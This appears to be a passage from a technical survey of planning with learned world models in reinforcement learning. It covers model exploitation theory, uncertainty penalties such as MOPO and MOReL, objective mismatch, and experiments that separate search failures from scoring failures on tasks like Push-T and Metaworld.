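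At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training. Precise tricks are less likely to work when the model's response is partly random. At 1.30 the controller learned a more cautious strategy with a lower score, and Ha and Schmidhuber warn that too much randomness makes the game too hard to learn. They had to test in the real game at all five temperatures to find that 1.15 was best. Because they chose the best temperature using the same games that produced its score, the score of 1,092 is probably slightly too high.

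### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Researchers call this model exploitation. In the usual sense, which *RENEW* (2026) spells out, a policy finds transitions that the model misjudges and uses them to get high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this into a mathematical relation between the real environment and the model. Let $J(\pi)$ be the real expected return of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

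$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

A model is exploitable if it ranks at least one pair of policies the wrong way round. A model that adds 2 to every return is badly optimistic but not exploitable, because the ranking stays the same. A model counts as exploitable if it could mislead an optimizer, even if no optimizer ever comes across the reversed pair.

The paper's main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. Over such a set, a model must rank some worse policy above a better one unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or unless all the policies have equal returns in reality or in the model, which is a useless case. This rules out a simplified model whose only error is to rate some policies as equal when one is slightly better. Planning with such a model might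 lose a little return, but the model would never favour the worse policy.

The proof compares the directions in which a policy can improve. Suppose two numbers describe a policy, such as the probabilities of pushing on the left when the block is far from its goal and when it is near.

1. At any given policy, the gradient of the real return shows how the return would respond to a small change in each number. Say it is $(2, 1)$ in reality and $(1, 2)$ in the model.
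2. Raise the first number slightly and lower the second by the same amount. The real return changes in proportion to $2 - 1 = 1$, so it rises. The model's return changes in proportion to $1 - 2 = -1$, so it falls.
3. The policies before and after this step are a reversed pair.
4. Such a step always exists unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction or one of them is zero. A model without reversals must therefore agree with reality about the best direction of change at every policy where both gradients are nonzero.
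5. If it does, the two rankings are identical.

The last and hardest step uses the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. If two such functions agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere, so agreement near one policy extends to all policies.

Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed amount of the best. It applies to nearly deterministic policies too. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies isn't guaranteed to work either. In the related problem of reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a stated reward but badly on the one its designer intended, any finite list of policies has a simplified reward that never reverses a ranking, barring a degenerate case. The paper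 gives a counterexample showing that the same conditions don't guarantee such a simplification for models.

The theorem is weaker in practice than the title suggests. It covers only finite numbers of states and actions, so it doesn't apply to a robot that works from images and chooses among continuous pushes. The size of the reversals matters to a designer, and they may be tiny. A model that is wrong by one part in a billion is exploitable in this sense, just like a model that lets the agent put out fireballs at will. If every policy in a set has a real return within 1 of the best, a reversal inside that set can lower the real return by at most 1.

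### The safe horizon

The same paper therefore introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$ so that small reversals don't count. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better in reality by more than $\varepsilon$ but the model rates the other higher by more than $\varepsilon$. The model's errors for the two policies then add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one error exceeds $\varepsilon$. The tight form of the simulation lemma bounds the error for any policy. If that bound is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the model is not $\varepsilon$-exploitable.

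Solving for the planning horizon gives

$$H(\varepsilon, d) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/d}}{2}.$$

As in the simulation lemma, $d$ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The effective horizon of an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. If the effective horizon is at most $H$, the model can't rank a policy above one that is actually better by more than $\varepsilon$.

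With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, the root is $\sqrt{0 + 4/0.01} = 20$, so the safe horizon is $(2 + 20)/2 = 11$ steps. With an error of 0.0001, the root is 200 and the horizon is 101 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold. The paper also gives a simpler, slightly stricter rule, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/d}$, which comes to 10 and 100 steps in these examples.

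A fixed tolerance also gets stricter as the horizon grows, because the largest possible return grows too. A reversal of 1 is about a tenth of that return at 11 steps, but only about a hundredth at 101. If a designer accepts reversals of up to a tenth of the largest return at 100 steps, the tolerance is 10 and the model may misplace at most 0.11% of the probability in any state.

Some problems reach this limit, so no general formula could guarantee a longer horizon. But the limit is a worst case. Like the simulation lemma, it treats a model that is always 1 millimetre off as completely wrong ($d = 1$), which leaves a safe horizon of just 2 steps for a tolerance of 1.

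Working planners don't always overrate their actions by much. *Dream-MPC* (2026) improves its actions by following the gradient of the predicted return. On a task in which a two-jointed arm swings itself upright, its predicted and actual returns differed little in 30 test episodes. The paper attributes this to the short planning horizon and replanning at every step, but doesn't assume that models of other tasks are as accurate.

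In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its return, including some that use gradients and some that use random sampling. The average overestimate was 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. The researchers expected some optimism because they had trained the value estimate towards the upper end of the possible returns. The overestimates were nearly the same across planners, so the researchers found no evidence that their gradient-based method exploited the model more than sampling did. Most of the gap therefore seems to be harmless error that all candidate plans share. The average gap can't confirm this, however, because it doesn't show whether a planner passed over a better plan.

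### Averaging over several models

A planner can use several models so that it depends less on the errors of any one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately to make the same prediction. The networks differ because they start from different random parameters and usually train on different random samples of the data. Each network in PETS outputs a probability distribution over next states, so it can also represent randomness in the environment.

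*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes how PETS scores a plan. PETS starts many imagined copies of the agent, called particles, from the current state. For each action in the plan, a model predicts a distribution over each particle's next state, and PETS draws one state from it. The plan's score is the average return over all the particles.

Averaging the predictions of several models reduces the overrating of the top-rated candidate. If five models made independent errors, each with standard deviation $s$, their average error would have a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt5$, or about $0.45s$. The expected overrating of the top-rated of 9,000 equally good candidates would then drop from $3.8s$ to $1.7s$. On a simulated running task, the model-free methods SAC and PPO needed 8 and 125 times as many samples as PETS to reach the same performance.

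Real ensembles gain less than this calculation suggests, because their members have similar designs and learn from the same recordings. If nobody recorded pushes near the end of the crossbar, all five networks may wrongly predict that the block slides, and averaging can't remove a shared error. PETS also doesn't penalize disagreement between models, so a plan may still get the best average score when three models predict a very high return and two predict a poor one. Running several models on many particles also multiplies the computation needed for every plan, a serious drawback for image models that already take seconds or minutes to plan.

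### Penalizing what the model doesn't know

Offline learning calls for more caution, because the agent can't discover a mistake by trying it. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ estimates the model's uncertainty about the action, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any member of an ensemble predicts. The agent then trains on the penalized rewards as if they were real.

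The effect depends heavily on $\lambda$. Suppose a robot has three options.

| Option | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar push | 10 | 4 | 9.2 | 6 | −70 |
| Familiar push | 8 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 7.5 | −2 |
| Stand still | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a weak penalty, the robot chooses the unfamiliar push based on a doubtful prediction. With a moderate penalty, it chooses the familiar push, and with a very strong one, it doesn't move.

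If MOPO's penalty is at least as large as the harm the model's errors can do, the policy it learns is guaranteed to be nearly as good as any other policy that stays where the uncertainty is low. The guarantee is of little use for comparison with policies that pass through uncertain states, even if one of them is the best. The condition on the penalty is also hard to check, because the members of an ensemble can agree closely where all of them are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

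*MOReL* (2020) instead divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. Inside the model, an unknown pair leads to HALT, a low-reward state that the agent can't leave. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version uses an ensemble and counts a pair as unknown if any two members predict next states that are further apart than a threshold.

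MOPO and MOReL treat a short stretch of uncertainty differently. Suppose a robot must cross a doorway that the recordings barely show. MOPO penalises the few steps in the doorway, but the robot can still collect the reward on the far side. MOReL ends the imagined run at the first unknown step, so the robot learns nothing about the far side and stays in the first room.

*Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) explains that, with plenty of data, MOReL's possible loss depends mainly on how soon the best policy would leave the known region. This enters through the factor $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps before it leaves. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 0.90 if the best policy leaves after 10 steps and 0.05 if it leaves after 300. MOReL therefore loses little when the data cover most of what the best policy would do, but may lose almost everything when they don't.

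It is less clear how much the absorbing state contributed to MOReL's own results. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared the MOReL paper with its published code and found that the code had no absorbing state, which the paper calls HALT. The code also used a different penalty size and a hand-written reward function instead of the learned one described in the paper.

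### Pessimism on physical robots

Both methods became known for their results on simulated benchmarks. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied MOPO's penalty to two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Its system, RWM-U, predicts measurements of the robot's body and joints (45 numbers for ANYmal D) instead of images. Five prediction heads share one recurrent network. The spread between the heads' average predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the spread that each head predicts around its own average estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

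The policy trained on 100-step rollouts. On the ANYmal D robot, the epistemic estimate rose with the real prediction error over a rollout, while the aleatoric estimate stayed low. A useful penalty needs to rise with the error in this way. But the five heads read the same features from the shared network, so an error in those features affects all five and may not make them disagree.

Li and colleagues varied the penalty. At $\lambda = 0.5$ or below, policies got high rewards in the model but fell, collided or failed to walk outside it. At 2.0 or above, the robots stood in place or made small, useless movements. At 1.0 they walked well. As with Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature, the researchers identified the good setting by testing the policies outside the model. Offline training avoids risky trials while the policy is learning, but choosing the penalty still requires them.

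Results from the same training method without the penalty support the claim that overrating was the problem. In simulated walking tasks, the resulting policies collided and fell. When an arm only had to reach a target, omitting the penalty mattered less, as long as the data covered the task well.

Li and colleagues also trained ANYmal D policies on a million recorded steps, varying the mix of simulated and real data, and tested them on the physical robot.

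| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The best mixture outperformed the policy that collected the data, which scored 0.79, so an offline agent with a penalty can improve on its own data. It also slightly outperformed a model-free policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator, which scored 0.88. Adding more real data beyond that point reduced performance. Li and colleagues explain that the real recordings contained few risky moments, such as the start of a fall, while the simulated ones contained many. The penalty can keep a policy away from situations the model hasn't learned, but it doesn't help the model learn how a fall begins.

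This problem is more severe in driving. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFER* that logs of competent driving rarely show what happens when a car brakes later or pulls out earlier than a good driver would. A planner that stays within the logged behaviour can rely on its model's predictions but can hardly drive better than the logged drivers. If it searches beyond the logs, it will favour manoeuvres whose value the model overestimates. Experience of those manoeuvres would correct the model, but a pessimistic planner avoids them.

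## Which errors spoil a plan, and when is the search to blame instead?

Developers usually train a world model to predict what comes next and then use it to decide what to do, but the model that predicts best does not always lead to the best decisions. A Push-T model that gets the table's colour slightly wrong in every pixel has a large total error but may still produce good plans. A model that gets only the last few millimetres of the T's crossbar wrong has a tiny total error but can spoil any plan that pushes there.

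Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training raises the model's likelihood, the probability it assigns to the recorded next states, without regard to the reward the planner seeks. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated runner, then planned with each model using the PETS method. Models with a higher likelihood on recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward. Likelihood on data spread over the whole range of states showed no clear relationship with reward.

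They also searched for changes to a cart model that would lower its reward without lowering its likelihood, altering only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, even though the altered model predicted the recordings slightly better than the original. Ordinary training doesn't look for such changes, so the experiment doesn't show how often they arise by accident.

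One attempted remedy gave more weight in training to transitions near the best known trajectory, which reduced the data needed for the cart task. But the method requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Results also got worse when the training data stayed too close to the trajectory, because a planner that samples its actions at random will stray from it.

Value-aware model learning instead penalizes an error by how much it changes the expected return:

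$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P-\hat P\big)(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big|$$

The same product of probability error and expected return appears in the exact version of the simulation lemma, so confusing two equally good states again does no harm. MuZero follows a similar idea. The drawbacks of this approach are that $V$ usually comes from another network that has errors too, and that the resulting model suits only one set of rewards. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey the remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and say that how best to train the model is unresolved.

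### Errors that reach the decision

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured the mismatch in a world small enough that they could tell exactly which errors matter. An agent in an 8-by-8 grid has 60 steps to pick up a key, open the only door in a wall and reach a goal on the other side. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six matter to the decision: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a colour that never changes and an object that wanders.

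The comparison covered 55 models. Forty-eight used the true rules but added random noise at every predicted step, with eight levels of noise on the relevant numbers combined with six on the irrelevant ones. The other seven were neural networks trained on recorded moves. Each model was used with the same kind of planner, which tries every sequence of a few moves, looks up the exact value of each predicted end state, executes the first move of the best sequence and plans again.

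The researchers then compared two measures of error over ten-step rollouts. Total error averages the squared error over all twelve numbers. Decision-relevant prediction error counts only the six that matter:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2$$

Here $\hat s_{t,j}$ and $s_{t,j}$ are the predicted and real values of number $j$ after $t$ steps, and $H$ is 10. The weight $w_j$ reflects how much changing number $j$ would change the best achievable return, so it is zero for the distractions.

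Across the 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.84 with decision-relevant error but only −0.25 with total error. Two of the noisy models had nearly equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. Planning succeeded in 97% of episodes with the first model, which had noise only on the distractions, and this matched the success rate with the exact rules. It succeeded in 37% with the second, which had noise mainly on the relevant numbers.

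To some extent the design guarantees this result. The planner uses only the relevant numbers, so noise on the others can't affect it. Planners that work from images are less selective. DINO-WM's planning objective covers the whole scene, so an error in the background can affect the choice if it differs between candidate plans. The experiment does show how little a developer can learn from a total error. Small errors on the relevant numbers were also harmless, because the planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell. Success stayed at 97% with noise of up to a tenth of a cell per step, but fell to 85% at a fifth and 37% at about a third. Looking further ahead made noise on the relevant numbers more harmful, since it builds up along the rollout.

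Which details matter also depends on the task. In a second task in the same grid, the fixed colour determined which of two goals was safe and which was a trap. A model with noise on that colour succeeded 97% of the time in the first task but only 82% in the second. A model with the same noise on an irrelevant flickering signal stayed at 97%, though its total error was slightly larger. This is awkward for models like DINO-WM that are meant to plan towards any goal image, because no fixed list of important details will suit every goal.

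The seven neural networks are closer to real practice, and neither measure ranked them correctly.

| Training of the network | Success | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 moves, all errors weighted equally | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| Same, with extra weight on key pickups and door openings | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| Same, with less weight on the relevant numbers | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
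| Same, with more weight on the relevant numbers | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Same, without the irrelevant numbers | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| 12,000 moves, all errors weighted equally | 70% | 0.355 | 0.383 |
| 4,000 moves, all errors weighted equally | 47% | 0.187 | 0.125 |

The network with the lowest error on both measures did worst. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its rollouts drifting away from the states it had trained on. Among the seven networks, both measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so larger errors went with slightly more success, but seven is too few to conclude much.

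Another network, trained on 12,000 purely random moves, shows that a low average error can include a mistake that makes planning fail. An agent that moves at random rarely picks up the key, so the network never learned what happens when it does. At the moment of pickup it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Every imagined route to the goal therefore ended at a closed door, and the agent wandered around the first room and never succeeded. Yet the network's average error on that number was 0.070, lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on more balanced data.

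The measure also requires someone to know what is relevant. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the weights from data, about 40% of the weight fell on distractions, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. *ATM* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require this knowledge. It measures how well one can infer the agent's action from the latent states before and after a step. Across three tasks, this tracked planning success much better than prediction loss did. A model whose latent states barely change with the action can have a low loss, but a planner can't use it to choose between actions.

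### Scoring a known solution

A plan can fail even when the model makes no errors. In a search failure, the planner never tried a good plan that the model would have scored above the one it chose. In a scoring failure, the model scored a bad plan at least as highly as a good one. More search may fix the first, and a better model or cost function may fix the second, but the failed plan alone doesn't show which one occurred.

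Jia and colleagues separate them with a method from machine translation, where researchers score a correct translation to find out whether the program's search missed it. They take 30 steps from a demonstration, replay them in the simulator and use the final image as the goal, so the demonstrator's actions $\bar a$ are a plan that works. If the planner fails on that task, they compute the cost of $\bar a$ in the same way as for any other candidate. The failure counts as a search failure if

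$$c(\bar a) < \min_{a\in\mathcal C} c(a),$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the set of candidates that CEM evaluated. Otherwise it counts as a scoring failure. In one Push-T task, the known solution had a predicted cost of 0.091 and the best recorded CEM candidate had 0.33. CEM would have chosen the known solution if it had come across it.

| Environment | World model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
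| Push-T | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall (reach a goal through a door) | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld (arm tasks such as opening a door) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa (simulated kitchen) | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

A more direct check on Push-T supports these labels. On 64 other tasks, Jia and colleagues recorded 900 of the 9,000 candidates in each search and ran those 900 in the simulator. CEM failed 20 of the tasks. The recorded candidates included a successful plan for only 3 of these, so ranking them perfectly would not have solved the other 17. In those 17, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 candidates.

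To test whether the cost or the predictions were at fault on Metaworld, the researchers computed the cost of each executed plan twice, once from the image the model predicted and once from the image the simulator produced. They scored each version by the chance that a randomly chosen success had a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The cost scored 0.94 on real outcomes but only 0.54 on predicted ones. The distance to the goal image was therefore a sensible cost, but the predictions made it nearly useless. The known solutions had a real cost of 0, but the model gave them 0.58, higher than the 0.32 it gave CEM's choices. The real cost of CEM's choices was a median of 2.3 times the predicted cost. Selecting from many noisy estimates would produce this kind of underestimate.

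The labels also predicted which remedies would work. With DINO-WM, a search four times as large raised success on Push-T from 62 to 70 of 96 episodes. On Metaworld it found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but success went from 45 to 43. The contrast was weaker with JEPA-WM, where the larger search raised Metaworld success from 27 to 34, a gain that could be chance. Adding similar stretches of other demonstrations to CEM's final candidates repaired 30 Push-T failures across the two models, all of them search failures. None of the 10 scoring failures improved.

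When a world model scores plans badly, planning can work better without it. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging the 30 most similar demonstration stretches and executing the result solved 127. Using a world model to choose among the same 30 solved 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM. Part of averaging's advantage comes from information about the goal, because the method looks up demonstrations by where the robot's hand starts and where it should end. Without the end position, averaging solved only 13 tasks.

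Each label is based only on comparing one known solution with the candidates CEM tried. After a search failure, a larger search may still fail, because good plans may be extremely rare. In a scoring failure, CEM may also have missed some other plan that the model would have rated correctly.

### Changing the search and leaving the model alone

Yin and colleagues kept the models, cost functions and number of rollouts the same and changed only how CEM draws its samples.

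DINO-WM and similar models take actions in blocks of five, but CEM samples each of the five independently. Independent pushes largely cancel out, so the pusher jitters and makes little progress. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, the average of five has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$. In the Push-T training data, neighbouring actions are very similar, and the block averages have a standard deviation of 0.89. About 5% of CEM's first samples have a block average of at least 0.89 in magnitude. Sampling larger individual actions would raise this share but would also make the jitter worse.

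Rate-matched CEM draws one action per block and repeats it five times, so on Push-T it searches over 10 numbers instead of 50. It did better in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks.

| Tasks | Episodes | Failures with standard CEM | Failures with rate-matched CEM | Share avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 396 | 65 | 43 | 34% |
| Wall and PointMaze | 792 | 70 | 18 | 74% |
| All | 1,188 | 135 | 61 | 55% |

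If another planner avoids a failure with the same model, cost function and number of rollouts, the model didn't make that failure inevitable. At least 55% of the reported failures were therefore due to the planner, or at least 38% at 95% confidence. A better planner could only raise this share. The effect is large compared with the differences that researchers usually publish. On Wall, replacing DINO-WM's predictor with a newer one removed 2 of 13 failures, while changing the sampling removed 11.

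On Push-T, the net improvement from rate-matched CEM came from better final pusher positions, which the official criterion counts along with the block's position. In the JEPA-WM episodes, failures fell from 34 to 21. Failures where only the pusher ended in the wrong place fell from 18 to 5, while those where the block was wrong stayed at 16.

Yin and colleagues also define search error more broadly than Jia and colleagues define search failure. It includes any failure that another planner could avoid, whether the original planner missed a good plan or chose one that the model overrated outside its training data. Yin and colleagues measured the overrating separately on 24 Push-T tasks, using a second planner that returns the single best-scoring plan instead of CEM's average of good ones. When this planner repeated its actions in blocks, its plans had a median predicted cost of 0.132 and a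 real cost of 0.535. About 35% of its five-step movements were outside the range of the training data, and its successes fell from 11 to 6.

CEM's plans stayed almost entirely inside that range with either way of sampling, so this doesn't explain why rate-matched CEM did better. But the model still underestimated the cost of standard CEM's plans, predicting 0.089 when the real cost was 0.147. For rate-matched CEM, it predicted 0.075 and the real cost was 0.081. Some of the 55% may therefore come from more accurate predictions, and not only from finding plans that the old search missed.

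### Putting the true dynamics into the planner

Another way to measure how much the model's errors hurt planning is to replace the model with a perfect one. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this for planners built on LeWorldModel. It ran every candidate plan in the real simulator, encoded the result and scored it, using the same cost function and number of samples as before. Each task had 600 episodes.

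| Task | Success with the learned model | Success with the true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (reach a goal through a doorway) | 87.7% | 85.5% |
| OGBench-Cube (move a block to a target) | 66.2% | 76.8% |

Perfect prediction brought no gain on Two-Room and removed just under a third of the failures on OGBench-Cube. The researchers looked at the candidate plans in the failed episodes at two points where the robot replanned. In 86 of the 87 failures on Two-Room and 127 of the 139 on OGBench-Cube, no candidate at either point reached the goal. When a set of candidates did contain successful plans, the cost function nearly always ranked one of them first.

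Gao and colleagues conclude that the search is the bottleneck, but the test can't fully separate the search from the cost. When successful plans appeared, they made up 93 to 95% of the candidates, which suggests that the recorded sets had already converged. CEM may have gone wrong because it never tried a route through the doorway, or because the cost didn't score a plan any better for first moving towards the door. Either way, the experiment rules out prediction error as the main cause of failure on Two-Room. The researchers limit their claim to the original cost and budget, and they left Push-T out of the test because of a problem with its simulated physics.

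A further experiment suggests that the search is at fault. With the learned model and cost function unchanged, starting CEM from a similar demonstration instead of from random actions raised success to 98.2% on Two-Room and 88.3% on OGBench-Cube, both higher than with the true dynamics. On Reacher, where a jointed arm moves its tip to a target, the same change lowered success from 83.2% to 64.8%, so a demonstration can also start the search in the wrong place.

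Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, replaced one part of the planner at a time with the simulator. The small Push-T model was trained on 164 demonstrations and receives the positions of the pusher and the block directly instead of inferring them from images. A learned policy proposes a 12-step plan, the planner adds random variations to make 256 candidates, and the model predicts and scores their outcomes. The main measure is coverage, the largest overlap between the block and its target during an episode.

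In this system, scoring was the weak part. When the simulator scored the policy's proposals exactly, coverage rose by 12.2 percentage points, and it rose in all 15 training runs. Using the simulator to generate the proposals while the model still scored them brought no detectable gain.

The starting point of the search mattered even more than the model. The planner could centre its candidates on a new proposal from the policy or on its own previous plan, shifted forward by one step. With the true dynamics in both cases, it reached 89.9% coverage from the policy's proposals and only 49.4% from its previous plans.

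Pandya also tested whether wider training data would improve the scores, branching off from the demonstrations in the simulator by adding random changes to the recorded actions. The model could then learn the results of pushes that no demonstrator had made. Coverage rose from 43.8% to 78.4%, and the rank correlation between predicted and true costs rose from 0.49 to 0.80. Even then, the model predicted that the chosen plans would make 10.9 pixels of progress on average, and they made only 1.2. The planner's coverage was about the same as that of a policy that copied the demonstrations, which reached 78.3%, and the planner succeeded less often than Diffusion Policy.

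### When the estimate of future value is wrong

Planners that work from rewards often look only a few steps ahead and use a value function, or critic, to estimate the return after that. This adds another source of scoring error, because the value function may overrate a state that the model predicted correctly.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first show that search can fail even if both are perfect. In their example, an agent must choose one particular action out of $A$ at every step, and any other choice leads to a dead end. If the planner tries $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions, the chance that at least one avoids the dead end is

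$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\Big)^m.$$

With 10 possible actions at each step and 1,000 randomly sampled sequences, the chance of finding the one correct sequence is 63% for three steps and about one in ten million for ten steps. This is a worst case for random sampling because partly correct sequences score no better than entirely wrong ones. An agent that followed the perfect value function would make no mistakes.

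The main experiment compares two similar learning methods, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 normally chooses its actions by search. MR.Q learns a model only to improve its internal representation of states, and its policy chooses actions directly. The researchers tested both methods with and without the same search on 17 simulated control tasks. The two models were about equally accurate over the three steps of the search, but search improved TD-MPC2 on 12 tasks and made MR.Q worse on 16, sometimes severely.

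Their explanation concerns how the value function learns. For each recorded step, its training target is the reward plus the estimated value of the action the policy would take next. When search collects the data, the recorded actions come from the search, so the value function must estimate the value of policy actions that rarely appear in the data, and it tends to overestimate them. MR.Q overestimated its returns on nearly every task once search collected its data, and search helped only on the task with the least overestimation.

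Their remedy trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,10} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return after action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\pi(s')$ is the policy's action there. The planner also uses the lowest of the ten networks' estimates when it scores a rollout, so an action scores well only if all ten estimates for it are high. The resulting system, MRS.Q, also differs from MR.Q in a few minor settings.

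| Benchmark (normalized score) | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The remedy undid most of the harm from search, which supports the explanation. But MRS.Q clearly beat the version without search only on HumanoidBench. Its gain on Gym was within the margin of error, and its score on the DeepMind Control Suite was slightly lower. In a separate test with 2 value functions instead of 10, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym but only 0.04 on the DeepMind Control Suite, so overestimation is a much bigger problem on some tasks than on others.

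Chang and colleagues conclude that overestimation matters more than model accuracy. That holds for planners that look three steps ahead, where prediction errors have little time to build up. It is less relevant to DINO-WM, which has no value function and rolls its model out over a whole 30-step plan.

### Why the studies disagree

The distance to the goal explains some of the disagreement. If the rollout stops short of the goal, the planner has to compare partial progress, which distance in image features measures poorly. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* tested sixteen Metaworld tasks with a learned model and with the real simulator as a perfect predictor, and found that a model guides planning only when the target is close to the end of the rollout. The usual Metaworld test puts the goal 100 steps away, so Jia and colleagues had to build shorter tasks for their diagnosis.

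The same pattern appears in Two-Room. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but 26% of goals 100 steps away. Among three saved versions of the model, the more accurate ones did better on near goals, but the least accurate one did best on distant goals. The paper attributes the distant failures to the planner's objective and finds that the model already encodes what the planner would need. A planner can therefore miss a distant goal because its objective scores plans poorly, even if every prediction is right.

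A more distant goal requires a longer rollout, which gives prediction errors more steps to grow. Jia and colleagues doubled the goal distance on Push-T to 60 steps and also doubled the length of the plans. With DINO-WM, 13 of 25 failures were scoring failures, compared with 3 of 20 at the shorter distance. With JEPA-WM, 18 of 19 failures were still search failures, so the distance at which scoring breaks down depends on the model.

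They also made the model's predictions worse by storing the predictor's numbers with fewer and fewer bits, while keeping everything else about Push-T the same. The table gives the share of CEM's failures on 32 tasks that were scoring failures, and how many of 96 new episodes CEM solved when its search started from demonstrations.

| Precision | DINO-WM: scoring failures | DINO-WM: episodes solved | JEPA-WM: scoring failures | JEPA-WM: episodes solved |
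|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 | 33% | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 0% | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 38% | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 73% | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Averaging demonstrations without a model solved 53 of the same episodes. Searching did far better than averaging with an accurate model and far worse with a bad one. So failures on Push-T come from the search only when the model is good enough.

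That helps explain why Pandya found that scoring was the weak part on Push-T, while Jia and colleagues found that it was the search. DINO-WM trained on about 18,500 trajectories, and its planner started from random actions. Pandya's model trained on 164 demonstrations plus the simulated branches, and its planner started from the plans of a policy trained on those demonstrations. This made the search easier in Pandya's system, but accurate prediction was probably harder. The two systems also use different cost functions and inputs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

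The remaining factor is how closely the plans resemble the training data. The Metaworld models had trained on the tasks they failed, but CEM's plans were unlike the demonstrations. When the search started from demonstrations, DINO-WM's successes on Metaworld rose from 45 to 88 of 112, with the same model and cost function. The plans stayed in a region where a low predicted cost did correspond to success. Pandya's branches had a similar effect by making the training data more like the plans.

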